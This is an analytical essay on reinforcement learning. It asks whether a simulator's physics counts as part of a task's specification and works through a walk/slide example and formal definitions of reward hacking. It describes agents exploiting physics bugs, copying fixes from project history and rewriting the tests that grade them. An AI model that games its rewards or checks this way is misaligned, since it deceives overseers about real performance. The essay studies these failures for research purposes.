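# Whether a simulator's dynamics count as part of the task specification

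## The question, and the model of a task it is asked in

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, which is a rule that turns what happens at each moment into a number, and a learning program (the agent) adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Much of this training happens in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times without damaging any hardware. The designer then relies on the simulator's physics as well as the reward. Agents sometimes score well in ways that nobody wanted. This is often called specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers disagree about whether the physics is part of that specification.

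A simulated robot described in *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues for the AI laboratory DeepMind, illustrates the disagreement. Its maker wanted it to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, the physics engine Box2D let one leg clip into the other, as solid legs cannot, and the overlap produced phantom forces that pushed the body along.

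The slide could be blamed on the reward or on the physics. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, mention that researchers teaching robots to walk have rewarded them at each time step in proportion to their forward motion. If Code Bullet did something similar, the robot was rewarded for travelling by any means, and a reward that required footsteps would have ruled out the slide. Someone who blames the physics would say that the reward was good and might well have produced walking if the simulated legs had been solid. Krakovna and colleagues trace the fault to "incorrect assumptions about simulator physics", yet they conclude that the robot's task was misspecified. A critic could agree that the physics was at fault but deny that this made the task misspecified.

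To argue about this with any precision, one needs a model in which the reward and the physics are separate objects.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T, the transition dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. I gives the probability of starting in each state, R is the reward function, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities in T depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

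In a robot simulator, T is the physics engine plus any rules the programmer has added. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, extends the word "physics" to the logic of a text parser, the state of a graphical interface and the responses of an external tool. For an agent that works on web pages, a bug in a form is part of T, just as faulty collision detection is for a robot.

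A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy it produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the discounted return of that sequence is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return.

There is another way to compute J, and it is the more useful one here. Define the visit count F(s, a) as the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ of a visit. Then

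J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a) = ⟨R, F⟩,

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action, and the angle brackets are shorthand for that sum. It works like a shop bill. R is the price list, F holds the quantities, and J is the total. The designer writes R. The quantities depend on the policy and on T, and the prices play no part in them. So if someone changes the physics and leaves both the reward and the policy alone, the quantities can change and the total with them.

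Many rewards depend on where the agent lands, so R takes the next state as well as the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues reduce this to R(s, a) by averaging over the possible next states, which they can do because they have already fixed T. The averaging makes the reward function depend on T, which matters if T might be wrong. A reward for reaching a state becomes a reward for each action in proportion to its chance of reaching that state. The example below avoids this by rewarding the agent for being at the goal, however it got there.

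The model also assumes that the agent cannot rewrite R. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because that computation defines the task. Reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, breaks the assumption.

### Walking and sliding

Take an invented task with two states, Start and Goal. The agent begins in Start. Goal is absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves it, and it yields a reward of 1 per step. Start yields nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. In Start the agent has two actions:

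- Walk reaches Goal with probability 0.5 per step, in the simulator and in reality alike.
- Slide reaches Goal with probability 0.9 per step in the simulator, because of a bug, and with probability 0.05 in reality.

If an attempt fails, the agent stays in Start and tries again.

Let p be the chance that the chosen action succeeds on a given step. The agent is still in Start at time t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the visit count for Start is the sum of (0.9(1 − p))ᵗ over all t, a geometric series equal to 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). The discounted weights of all the time steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the agent is always in one of the two states, so the visit count for Goal is 10 minus the count for Start. Since Goal has a reward of 1 and Start a reward of 0, the value J is the visit count for Goal.

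| Policy | Dynamics | p | Visit count, Start | Visit count, Goal (= J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Simulator and reality | 0.5 | 1.82 | 8.18 |
| Slide | Simulator | 0.9 | 1.10 | 8.90 |
| Slide | Reality | 0.05 | 6.90 | 3.10 |

An agent that maximises J in the simulator will slide, which gains 0.72 over walking in the simulator but loses 5.08 in reality. The reward function is the same in every row. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a value inversion as a pair of policies that two value functions rank in opposite orders, and model exploitation as the case where the two value functions share a reward but differ in their dynamics.

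Mixing the two actions does not help. Suppose the agent slides with probability q on each step and walks otherwise. Its chance of success per step is then 0.5 + 0.4q in the simulator and 0.5 − 0.45q in reality. Since J rises with p, increasing q raises J in the simulator but lowers it in reality. A learner that trains in the simulator by making small changes to its policy therefore gets worse in reality from the first update.

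A large error in the simulator need not have this effect. If sliding really worked with probability 0.6, the simulator's figure of 0.9 would be badly off, but sliding would be worth 8.44 in reality and still beat walking. The order flips only when the true probability falls below walking's 0.5.

"Reality" is ambiguous too. Code Bullet's robot was a figure made of blocks on a screen, and presumably had no physical counterpart. The second set of dynamics in the example can then only be the physics its maker had in mind, so the simulator is wrong relative to someone's intentions, in the same way that a reward is wrong. When the controller is meant for a real machine, the simulator can be wrong in a plainer sense, because the machine's dynamics can be measured.

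### Three answers

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" in a broad sense that includes the training environment and its dynamics as well as the reward.

On the narrow view, the reward (with discounting and the like) specifies the task, and the dynamics are the world in which the agent pursues it. Luo and colleagues divide the MDP this way, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a task as an MDP without the transition model.

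*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and holds that the agent should interpret the reward in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

On the broad view, the designer unintentionally asked for sliding by supplying a simulator in which it works. On the narrow view, the designer asked for time spent at Goal, and the agent learned something false about how to get there. The contextual reading starts from the designer's expectation that sliding would be hopeless. If it had been, adding a penalty for sliding to the reward would not have changed the agent's behaviour, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that sliding is acceptable. An agent that reasoned this way would be wary on discovering that sliding increases its reward.

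This is partly a dispute about terminology, but the choice affects which failures a definition covers. Skalse and colleagues define hacking by comparing two reward functions, such as a proxy reward used in training and the true reward, within one fixed environment. In the walk/slide example, the proxy and the true reward are the same function, so they rank policies identically and the definition does not count the slide as hacking, however badly it performs in reality. The slide would count only if someone first changed the true reward to penalize sliding. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), by contrast, presents a benchmark that plants exploitable flaws in an agent's environment and flags their use. Its categories of reward hack include the "logical bug", a flaw in the environment's source code. The same kind of trick as the slide can therefore count as reward hacking on the benchmark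 but fall outside the formal definition, so two reported rates of "reward hacking" may not measure the same thing.

The choice also affects what people fix. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment is too loosely constrained. The first kind generally calls for changing the reward, while the second usually calls for fixing bugs or enforcing limits that the designer had left implicit. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environmental constraints together specify a task.

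The walk/slide example shows that a successful repair is poor evidence of where the fault was, because either of two repairs works. The designer can correct the physics so that sliding succeeds with probability 0.05 in the simulator as well. The value of sliding there then falls to 3.10, and the agent walks. Or the designer can leave the bug in place and subtract 1 from the reward for every slide. The visit count for sliding in the simulator is 1.10, so its value falls from 8.90 to 7.80, below walking's 8.18, and the agent walks. Any penalty above about 0.65 would be enough.

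Penalizing sliding and fixing the collision code have different effects when circumstances change. The penalty stops one exploit, and only after somebody has noticed it. If legs can pass through each other, other gaits may exploit the same spurious forces, and fixing the collision code would deal with those too. But the penalty is part of the reward, so it still applies if the agent is moved to a second simulator with the same bug.

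Suppose an engineer builds a low-friction robot for which sliding succeeds nine times in ten. An agent trained in an accurate simulator of this robot, with the original reward, will slide and collect 8.90. An agent whose reward still includes the charge will walk and collect 8.18. Whether the second agent is making a mistake depends on why the designer objected to sliding. Two designers could use the same simulator and original reward but object for different reasons. If one only wanted the robot to get somewhere, the charge was a poor repair by the standard of Sutton and Barto, who advise that the reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved and not how to achieve it. If the other was an animator who needed a figure that walks, the gait itself was part of the goal, and a reward for forward motion was defective from the start, whether or not the simulator had a bug.

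## What textbooks and laboratories count as the task

A draft of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, supports the broad view. In it, Sutton and Barto (2015) wrote that "a complete specification of an environment defines a task", by which they meant one instance of the reinforcement learning problem. They count everything outside the agent as its environment, including whatever computes the reward. A task in this sense is a whole MDP, so changing the friction of the floor creates a new task even if the reward stays the same.

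A few pages later the same draft seems to favour the narrow view. Sutton and Barto already advise there that designers should use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. They also state the reward hypothesis, that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If the reward expresses the goal, the physics would seem to be separate from it.

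The two passages are compatible because one is about problem instances and the other is about goals. A problem instance is what a learning algorithm has to solve, and its solution depends on the dynamics. A goal is what the designer hopes to get from the solution. By the draft's definition, the simulator and reality in the walk/slide example are two tasks with the same goal, and sliding is the right solution to the simulator's task but a bad solution to the real one.

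The finished 2018 edition drops the sentence about a complete specification. Its chapter summary says instead that the interface between agent and environment defines a task, and lists actions, states and rewards. This definition seems narrower because it doesn't mention the dynamics, but the book's notation now makes the reward part of them. The book defines the dynamics of the MDP as a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s.

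In the walk/slide example, the buggy simulator has these entries for sliding:

p(Goal, 0 | Start, Slide) = 0.9
p(Start, 0 | Start, Slide) = 0.1

Correcting the collision code changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. Charging the agent 1 per slide leaves them at 0.9 and 0.1 but moves them to the entries with a reward of −1. Both repairs therefore edit the same table. To see them as repairs to different things, one has to split the function:

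p(s′, r | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × Pr(r | s, a, s′)

The combined notation can always be split, without losing information, into one factor for the physics and a second for the rule that assigns reward. Neither the combined notation nor the possibility of splitting it is therefore evidence for the broad or the narrow view.

### Writing the task on top of the world

Some researchers have argued for explicitly separating the task from the dynamics. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the usual specifications tie the objective to the dynamics, which makes it hard to reuse one without the other. White's MDP contains only states, actions and transition probabilities. The task is defined on this MDP and has four parts: a set of policies to consider, a reward function, a discount that can differ from one transition to the next, and an "interest function"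 that weights states by how much the user cares about them. Two agents in the same office, for example, could share its dynamics but have different goals, such as reaching the kitchen or the conference room.

Designers commonly mark the end of an episode by adding an absorbing state, which changes the dynamics. White instead sets the discount to zero on the final transition. Because the return multiplies each reward by all the preceding discounts, rewards after that transition add nothing to it. The policy's return is the same either way. A designer can therefore specify the end of an episode in the dynamics or in the objective, which suggests that the boundary between them is partly a matter of convention.

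One of White's demonstrations has a fault only in the objective. A simulated taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them across a small grid. It receives a penalty for each step and a slightly larger one for turning. In one version, the discount is zero whenever the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. The taxi picks up the passenger, then repeatedly drives off the platform and straight back, because each time it reaches the platform, the zero discount excludes all later penalties from the total. Driving to the destination would incur a larger penalty. The roads and steering work as they should, so the repair would be to the discount.

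White wanted modular software and simpler theory, and the paper does not discuss who is to blame when an agent exploits a bug. White also called the separation a significant change from current practice, so the paper is better evidence that the narrow usage is useful than that it is common.

Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar split to distinguish benchmarks that test mastery of complicated dynamics from those that test complicated objectives. Their task consists of the reward, the distribution of starting states, the discount and the horizon (when an episode ends). Moving a robot controller from a simulator to real hardware therefore changes the environment but not the task, because the robot still has to grasp the cup but the friction is different. They concede that the literature often uses "environment" for the entire MDP, and their own introduction does the same when it lists success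 criteria among the things an environment defines.

They also call the dynamics the "immutable laws" of the agent's world. The agent ordinarily can't change these laws, but the designer or anyone else with the simulator's source code can, and probably should if there is a bug.

These lists are harder to apply to recent work on coding models. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an environment consists of a software project as it stood on some past date, a description of a fault to repair, and hidden tests that supply the reward. The word "environment" now covers the task as well. If the people preparing such an environment carelessly leave the project's later history in it, the agent can look up the real repair instead of working one out. The paper treats this as reward hacking.

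When an agent copies a repair from a project's history, it is hard to say which part of the MDP is at fault. The repair passes the tests because it is correct, and the commands for reading the history work as they would on any programmer's computer. The problem is what the project contains when the agent starts work. Luo and colleagues include the starting state in the task, so by their list this task is misspecified. White's four parts do not include it, so two formalisms that both keep the dynamics out of the task can still differ on whether the designer specified the task badly.

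### DeepMind's case for the broad view

Krakovna and colleagues say that they use "task specification" broadly, to cover many aspects of developing an agent. They seem to want to separate the learning algorithm from everything else. In one of their examples, a designer wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The algorithm had worked correctly, so they blame the specification. By the same reasoning, the sliding robot's simulator would belong to the specification along with the reward, since neither is part of the algorithm.

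Krakovna and colleagues add that the same exploit can be valid or a problem depending on what one is trying to build. People who develop learning algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. When these developers use Atari games as a benchmark, Krakovna and colleagues say, it does not matter whether an agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. But a loophole is a nuisance to someone who wants the blocks stacked. In the walk/slide example, an algorithm that finds the slide can please its developer, but not an engineer who puts the resulting policy on a real robot.

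"Unimportant" is a slight overstatement, though. The benchmark's stated purpose is to find out whether algorithms can solve difficult tasks, and a high score does not show this if the loophole is easy to find. A crude algorithm that stumbled on the slide would outscore a better one that learned to walk, and the developer would draw the wrong conclusion about which to keep.

Krakovna and colleagues' main argument is that simulator bugs are relevant even to agents in the real world, where there is no simulator, because such bugs are instances of a broader "failure of abstraction". Suppose a designer builds a system to optimise traffic and assumes that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently clever agent might find one. The designer probably made the assumption without ever considering it, and Krakovna and colleagues expect this to happen more often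 as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

The two cases are alike in that the designer was wrong about the system the agent was acting on, and such mistakes will certainly outlast simulators. But the traffic agent's exploit works in the real world, because the agent models the infrastructure more accurately than the designer does. A robot that learns to slide in a faulty simulator fails on a real floor because what it learned is false. A more accurate model would fix the robot's problem, but it would only help the traffic agent find more exploits. To prevent those, the designer would have to patch the infrastructure or make the objective rule out tampering with it.

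Code Bullet's robot, oddly enough, belongs with the traffic system, because on the screen sliding really did work.

The argument establishes that wrong assumptions about the environment deserve attention, which the objection denied, but not that they are the same kind of error as a bad reward. Krakovna and colleagues themselves end with a list of challenges that separates capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function from avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain.

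### The designer's choice and the designer's belief

A more direct argument for the broad view starts from what the agent observes. The designer chose the simulator and put the agent in it, and the states and rewards the agent receives don't distinguish intended transitions from programming mistakes. Arriving at Goal by sliding looks like any other arrival. The reward doesn't determine the best behaviour by itself either, since a reward for time at Goal favours sliding in one simulator and walking in another. Dharna and colleagues also conclude from a boat-racing game that one cannot analyse the reward without the environment. On this argument, the designer asked for whatever behaviour scores best under the reward and the simulator together.

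The premises are true, but they concern the information the agent has, while the conclusion concerns what the designer asked for. Suppose a dispatcher gives a courier an address and a map showing a bridge that collapsed last year. The dispatcher chose the map, and the courier has no other. Most people would still say that the courier had the right address and a bad map. On hearing about the bridge, the dispatcher would replace only the map.

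A simulator of a real robot encodes what the designer believes about motors, joints and floors. If the designer learned that one of these beliefs was false, they would correct the simulator but still want the same behavior from the robot.

The broad view can accommodate some of this, because one can count the environment as part of the specification and still regard an error there as a false belief. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, tells designers to begin by specifying the "task environment" as fully as possible, which includes the performance measure, the environment, and the agent's actuators and sensors. For an automated taxi, the designer has to consider which side of the road it will drive on and whether it will meet snow, which is seldom a problem in Southern California. These details describe the place where the taxi will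 work. A designer who leaves out snow and sends the taxi to Alaska has made a mistake about the conditions there.

The same chapter has an example of a false belief in an agent that nobody designed. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If the ball is taken on the way, the beetle continues and makes the same plugging movements without it. Russell and Norvig say that evolution has built an assumption into the beetle's behaviour. It would be strange to call the beetle's goal wrong.

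Two difficulties limit the reply from belief without defeating it. The first is that designers also correct their rewards when they learn something. A designer who rewards a boat for hitting targets along a race course probably believes that a boat that hits them will also finish the race, and would change the reward on learning otherwise. Since designers are willing to correct both, simulators and rewards differ in what the designer checks them against. A designer checks a simulator against measurements of the robot, and a true reward against what they want. A proxy reward, such as the one for hitting targets, needs both kinds of check, because it is useful only if earning it in the real world leads to what the designer wants. So part of what the narrow view counts as the task is also a belief about the world.

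The other difficulty is that people sometimes falsify a simulator on purpose. The 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's book describes shaping, a training technique in which the designer starts with an easy problem and makes it harder as the agent improves, and mentions that this can involve changing the dynamics. A designer who halved gravity for the first stage of training would know that the simulator was wrong and would not want to correct it yet. The designer would believe only that what the agent learns under the false physics will help it later. If the agent learns a gait that is useless at full gravity, that belief was wrong, and the courier comparison applies again.

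### Games that stand for nothing else

The reply from belief applies only if there is something the simulator could be wrong about. In Go there is nothing, because the rules define the game and don't describe anything outside it. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised expert players in 2016 with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, it could not have been exploiting an inaccuracy in the rules. Much the same is true of an Atari game that researchers use as a benchmark, since its code is the game. The 2015 draft's definition, that a complete specification of the environment defines the task, fits these cases very well. If somebody fixes a bug in the game, scores on the new version are not strictly comparable with scores on the old one.

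A game's designer can also have false beliefs about the game, for instance that its walls are solid, but discovering the mistake does not determine what the designer should do about it. If a simulator models a real robot, we can measure the robot to find out which version of the simulator is more accurate. In a game, the designer can patch the wall or make walking through it part of the game, and neither version is more accurate. The designer may prefer the version they had in mind, but that is a preference about which game to have, and it seems fair to call it a choice of task.

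The broad view is therefore more convincing for self-contained games, and the narrow view for simulators of particular machines. Many benchmarks fall somewhere between. A simulated walker may correspond to no existing robot, yet people who cite its scores often want to draw conclusions about robots from them. *Intelligent Agents* plays down the distinction between "real" and "artificial" environments, arguing that what matters is how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, what it perceives and how well it does. That is sensible advice for judging how hard an agent will be to design, but deciding whether an exploit reveals a false belief requires knowing whether the artificial environment is supposed to represent anything.

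### What a definition can settle

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate entries in a troubleshooting table. The sign of reward hacking is that reward rises while real measures of performance do not, and the table advises looking for a loophole in the reward. The sign of a simulator bug is impossible behaviour, and the advice is to test whether a scripted policy can reproduce it. The sliding robot may well show both signs, so the table works better as a checklist than as a way to classify cases. The checks are useful whether or not one counts the simulator's dynamics as part of the task.

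The definition of reward hacking matters more when people measure how often it happens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, notes that the term covers several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a set of tests and manipulating the environment in which a program runs. It advises against pooling them into one rate. It cites a benchmark that found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning. The second rate is about 23 times the first, but the survey recommends reporting the absolute rates and the design of the tasks alongside any such multiple. A broader or narrower definition could change both rates, and there is no reason to expect them to change in proportion.

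Engineers would have to test whether a sliding robot works on a real floor, and ask its designer whether sliding would be acceptable if it worked. A definition can't answer either question. Suppose two engineers agree that the simulated legs overlapped, that real legs could not, and that the designer would have accepted any gait that worked on the hardware. They know enough to fix the simulator, even if they still disagree about whether the task was misspecified.

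## Definitions of reward hacking that hold the dynamics fixed

Mathematical definitions of reward hacking sidestep the argument about the simulator by allowing only one set of dynamics at a time. Skalse and colleagues take an MDP and remove the reward. What remains, (S, A, T, I, _, γ), they call the environment. They then put two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, into the same environment and compare how they rank policies. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

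J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let R₁ be the proxy reward and R₂ the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Hackability only means that such a switch exists, and the agent may never find it. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable whether it ranks a very good policy too low or a terrible one too high. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward function would give no credit for doing so.

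The paper's main example is a robot that earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. This pair is unhackable. If one set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it contains at least one more non-kitchen room. The other set can make up at most 1 by including the kitchen, so the owner never values it more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the attic alone scores 1 and the bedroom and kitchen together score 0, while the owner values them at 1 and 2.

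Ignoring differences in value between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it assigns more reward to the attic and bedroom together than to the kitchen (2 versus 1), while the owner values the kitchen more (3 versus 2.5).

This example has hardly any dynamics, since the attic gets clean whenever the policy is to clean it. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but it leaves out the case where the designer's simulator is wrong about whether the robot can climb the stairs.

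### Why unhackable pairs are rare

The robot has only eight policies because it either cleans each room or does not. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer safe. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the owner's reward from 1 to 0.5.

Theorem 1 in Skalse and colleagues' paper generalises this. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains some policy together with every small adjustment to it. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. Under the theorem's condition, if a proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial and rank any policies differently, the proxy is hackable.

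The reason is that value is linear in visit counts. In the shop bill comparison, two rewards are two price lists. Suppose an apple costs 1 on both lists, and a loaf costs 2 on the first and 3 on the second. A shopper who swaps one loaf for two and a half apples pays 0.5 more by the first list and 0.5 less by the second. Whenever relative prices differ, some swap raises one bill and lowers the other, and a tenth of that swap does too, so the shopper needs only a little freedom to vary the basket.

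The proof relies on small adjustments to a policy, which can shift the visit counts slightly in every direction the environment permits. If some nearby policies had equal returns under one of R₁ and R₂ but not the other, some small shift would raise J₁ and lower J₂. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same ties among nearby policies, and because returns are linear in the visit counts, the same holds for all other policies. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid this result, because both sets contain open sets.

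For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Theorem 2 states that for any reward R₁ there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. Gradually changing R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every preference, produces such a reward. Each preference becomes a tie before it reverses, so when the first tie replaces a preference, no preference has reversed yet. The path from R₁ to −R₁ must also avoid trivial rewards. To ensure that it can, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

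Both theorems hold for any T, provided that both rewards share it. They apply in a buggy simulator and in reality, but they do not compare the two.

### Falling below a trusted policy

If almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, hackability does not distinguish a sensible proxy from a hopeless one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. This excludes the true reward multiplied by −1, which would be disastrous to optimise but which no designer would have thought a good proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

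One of their tests uses a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. The cars optimised for the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380 under the optimised policy.

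In this definition, the dynamics determine the values of the two policies and which states the base policy visits, and therefore whether the proxy correlates with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same transition probabilities throughout, and their traffic test uses one simulator both to train the cars and to score them by the true reward. If that simulator misrepresented how drivers merge, the true score would be wrong too, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

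### More recent definitions

Most definitions from 2025 and 2026 also fix the dynamics. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, with a single transition function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if its best policy earns less true reward than the best policy available in the same environment. This test is stricter than a comparison with a base policy, because a mediocre policy fails it even if it beats the base policy. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking at the level of state-action pairs, as occurring wherever the proxy far exceeds the true reward. Under this definition, the transition function matters only for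 whether the agent reaches such a pair.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the idea to learning. A policy update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return, again under one transition model. Their experiments are less strict than their definition about holding the dynamics fixed. In one grid world, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. To detect reward hacking there, they changed the dynamics. They first taught their method the intended behavior using experience from a version without the bucket, then gave it a transition model free of the delusion to screen later updates.

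Surveys of language models sometimes leave out transitions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for an input x and an output y. Yet its taxonomy includes "environment-level exploitation", such as an agent rewriting the tests that grade it. The formula covers this case only if the proxy reward includes the environment, so that an output's score depends on what the output does to the test files.

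A definition can also treat the environment as unknown without comparing two environments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model the true environment as a random variable, but their agent knows the environment when it optimises the proxy, and they judge the result in that same environment. If such an agent slides, a false belief about the floor is not the cause. They also assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. A designer who starts penalising slides after watching an agent exploit a collision bug violates this assumption, because the penalty carries information about the bug.

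### The slide as a reward hack

In the walk/slide example, the proxy and the true reward are the same function, so the pair is unhackable both in the simulator and in reality. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues also rules out reward hacking in both. With walking as the base policy, the proxy and the true reward correlate perfectly, and in the simulator sliding earns more than walking (8.90 against 8.18). Sliding earns only 3.10 in reality, but it does not optimise the proxy there.

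The formal definition is narrower than ordinary usage. Skalse and colleagues open their paper with a list of unintended outcomes that includes an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillations. Dharna and colleagues cite the same paper for a loose definition, an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which covers glitches. The circuit meets the formal definition only if we assume a true reward that penalizes relying on outside signals.

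Similarly, for the slide, suppose the true reward subtracts a penalty c for every step on which the agent slides, and the proxy is unchanged. The true value of sliding in the simulator is then 8.90 − 1.10c, which equals walking's 8.18 when c is about 0.65, the same threshold as before. Above that threshold, walking has the higher true value, the pair is hackable, and an agent that slides is reward hacking by either definition. Below it, the designer dislikes sliding but still prefers it to walking overall. With c = 0.5, for example, sliding has a true value of 8.35.

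Mixed policies do not complicate this. If the agent slides with probability q and otherwise walks, its true value in the simulator is

10 − (1 + cq)/(0.55 + 0.36q).

When c is below about 0.65, the true value rises with q throughout, as the proxy value does, but when c is above that, the true value falls throughout. The two rewards therefore order the policies either identically or in reverse.

Setting the penalty c to about 5.28 would even give sliding the same value in the simulator as in reality, 3.10. But a designer who only wants the robot at Goal has no preference against sliding that would justify this penalty. It only expresses the effect of the collision bug in units of reward. If somebody later fixed the bug but forgot to remove the penalty, the agent would be penalized twice for the failure of sliding, and the value of sliding would drop to about −33.

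Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat bugs as a problem with the reward. They group bug exploitation with other cases of an over-optimistic reward, in which people misjudged which actions would maximise it. Their method asks people which of two trajectories they prefer and uses the answers to learn a correction to the proxy reward. If those people were judging the slide as a gait for a real robot, the correction would presumably penalise sliding. The robot would then walk, although the collision code would still be wrong.

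Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count the slide as hacking, but their proposed remedy would probably prevent it too. The remedy penalises a policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. In the traffic test, the best version raised the true reward to about −1,150, twice as good as the base policy's. For the robot, if the base policy always walks and never slides, the penalty for sliding would be infinite. Staying close to the base policy protects against errors in the reward, and also against errors in the simulator if it simulates the base policy's behaviour accurately.

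### When averaging brings the dynamics into the reward

These verdicts relied on a reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, Skalse and colleagues average it over T:

R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summed over s′.

Suppose the designer now gives a one-time reward of 1 for the step that takes the agent from Start to Goal, and no other reward. Sliding's averaged reward is its probability of success, which is 0.9 in the simulator and 0.05 in reality. Walking's averaged reward is 0.5 in both. Averaging under the two dynamics therefore turns one reward function into two. Someone who compared these two functions in the simulator would find a hackable pair, because the simulator's version favours sliding and reality's version favours walking. They would blame the reward, when the only error was in the simulator's physics.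 The definition, applied strictly, rules out this comparison because it requires a single T before any averaging.

The opposite confusion can also occur, for example between the arrival reward and a flat reward that gives 0.5 for every attempt to walk and 0.9 for every attempt to slide, whether or not it succeeds.

| Written reward | Dynamics | Average, Walk | Average, Slide | Value of walking | Value of sliding |
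|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival | Simulator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Flat | Simulator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 on arrival | Reality | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Flat | Reality | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 6.21 |

In the simulator the two rewards give every policy the same value. In reality the arrival reward favours walking, while the flat reward gives the robot a high return even if it gets nowhere. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls such a change S′-redistribution and defines it relative to given dynamics. It also notes that the reward for an impossible transition can change arbitrarily without affecting the average. If legs cannot overlap, a reward that subtracts a million for overlapping legs ranks gaits exactly as a reward that ignores overlap does, but the rankings differ once a bug lets the legs overlap.

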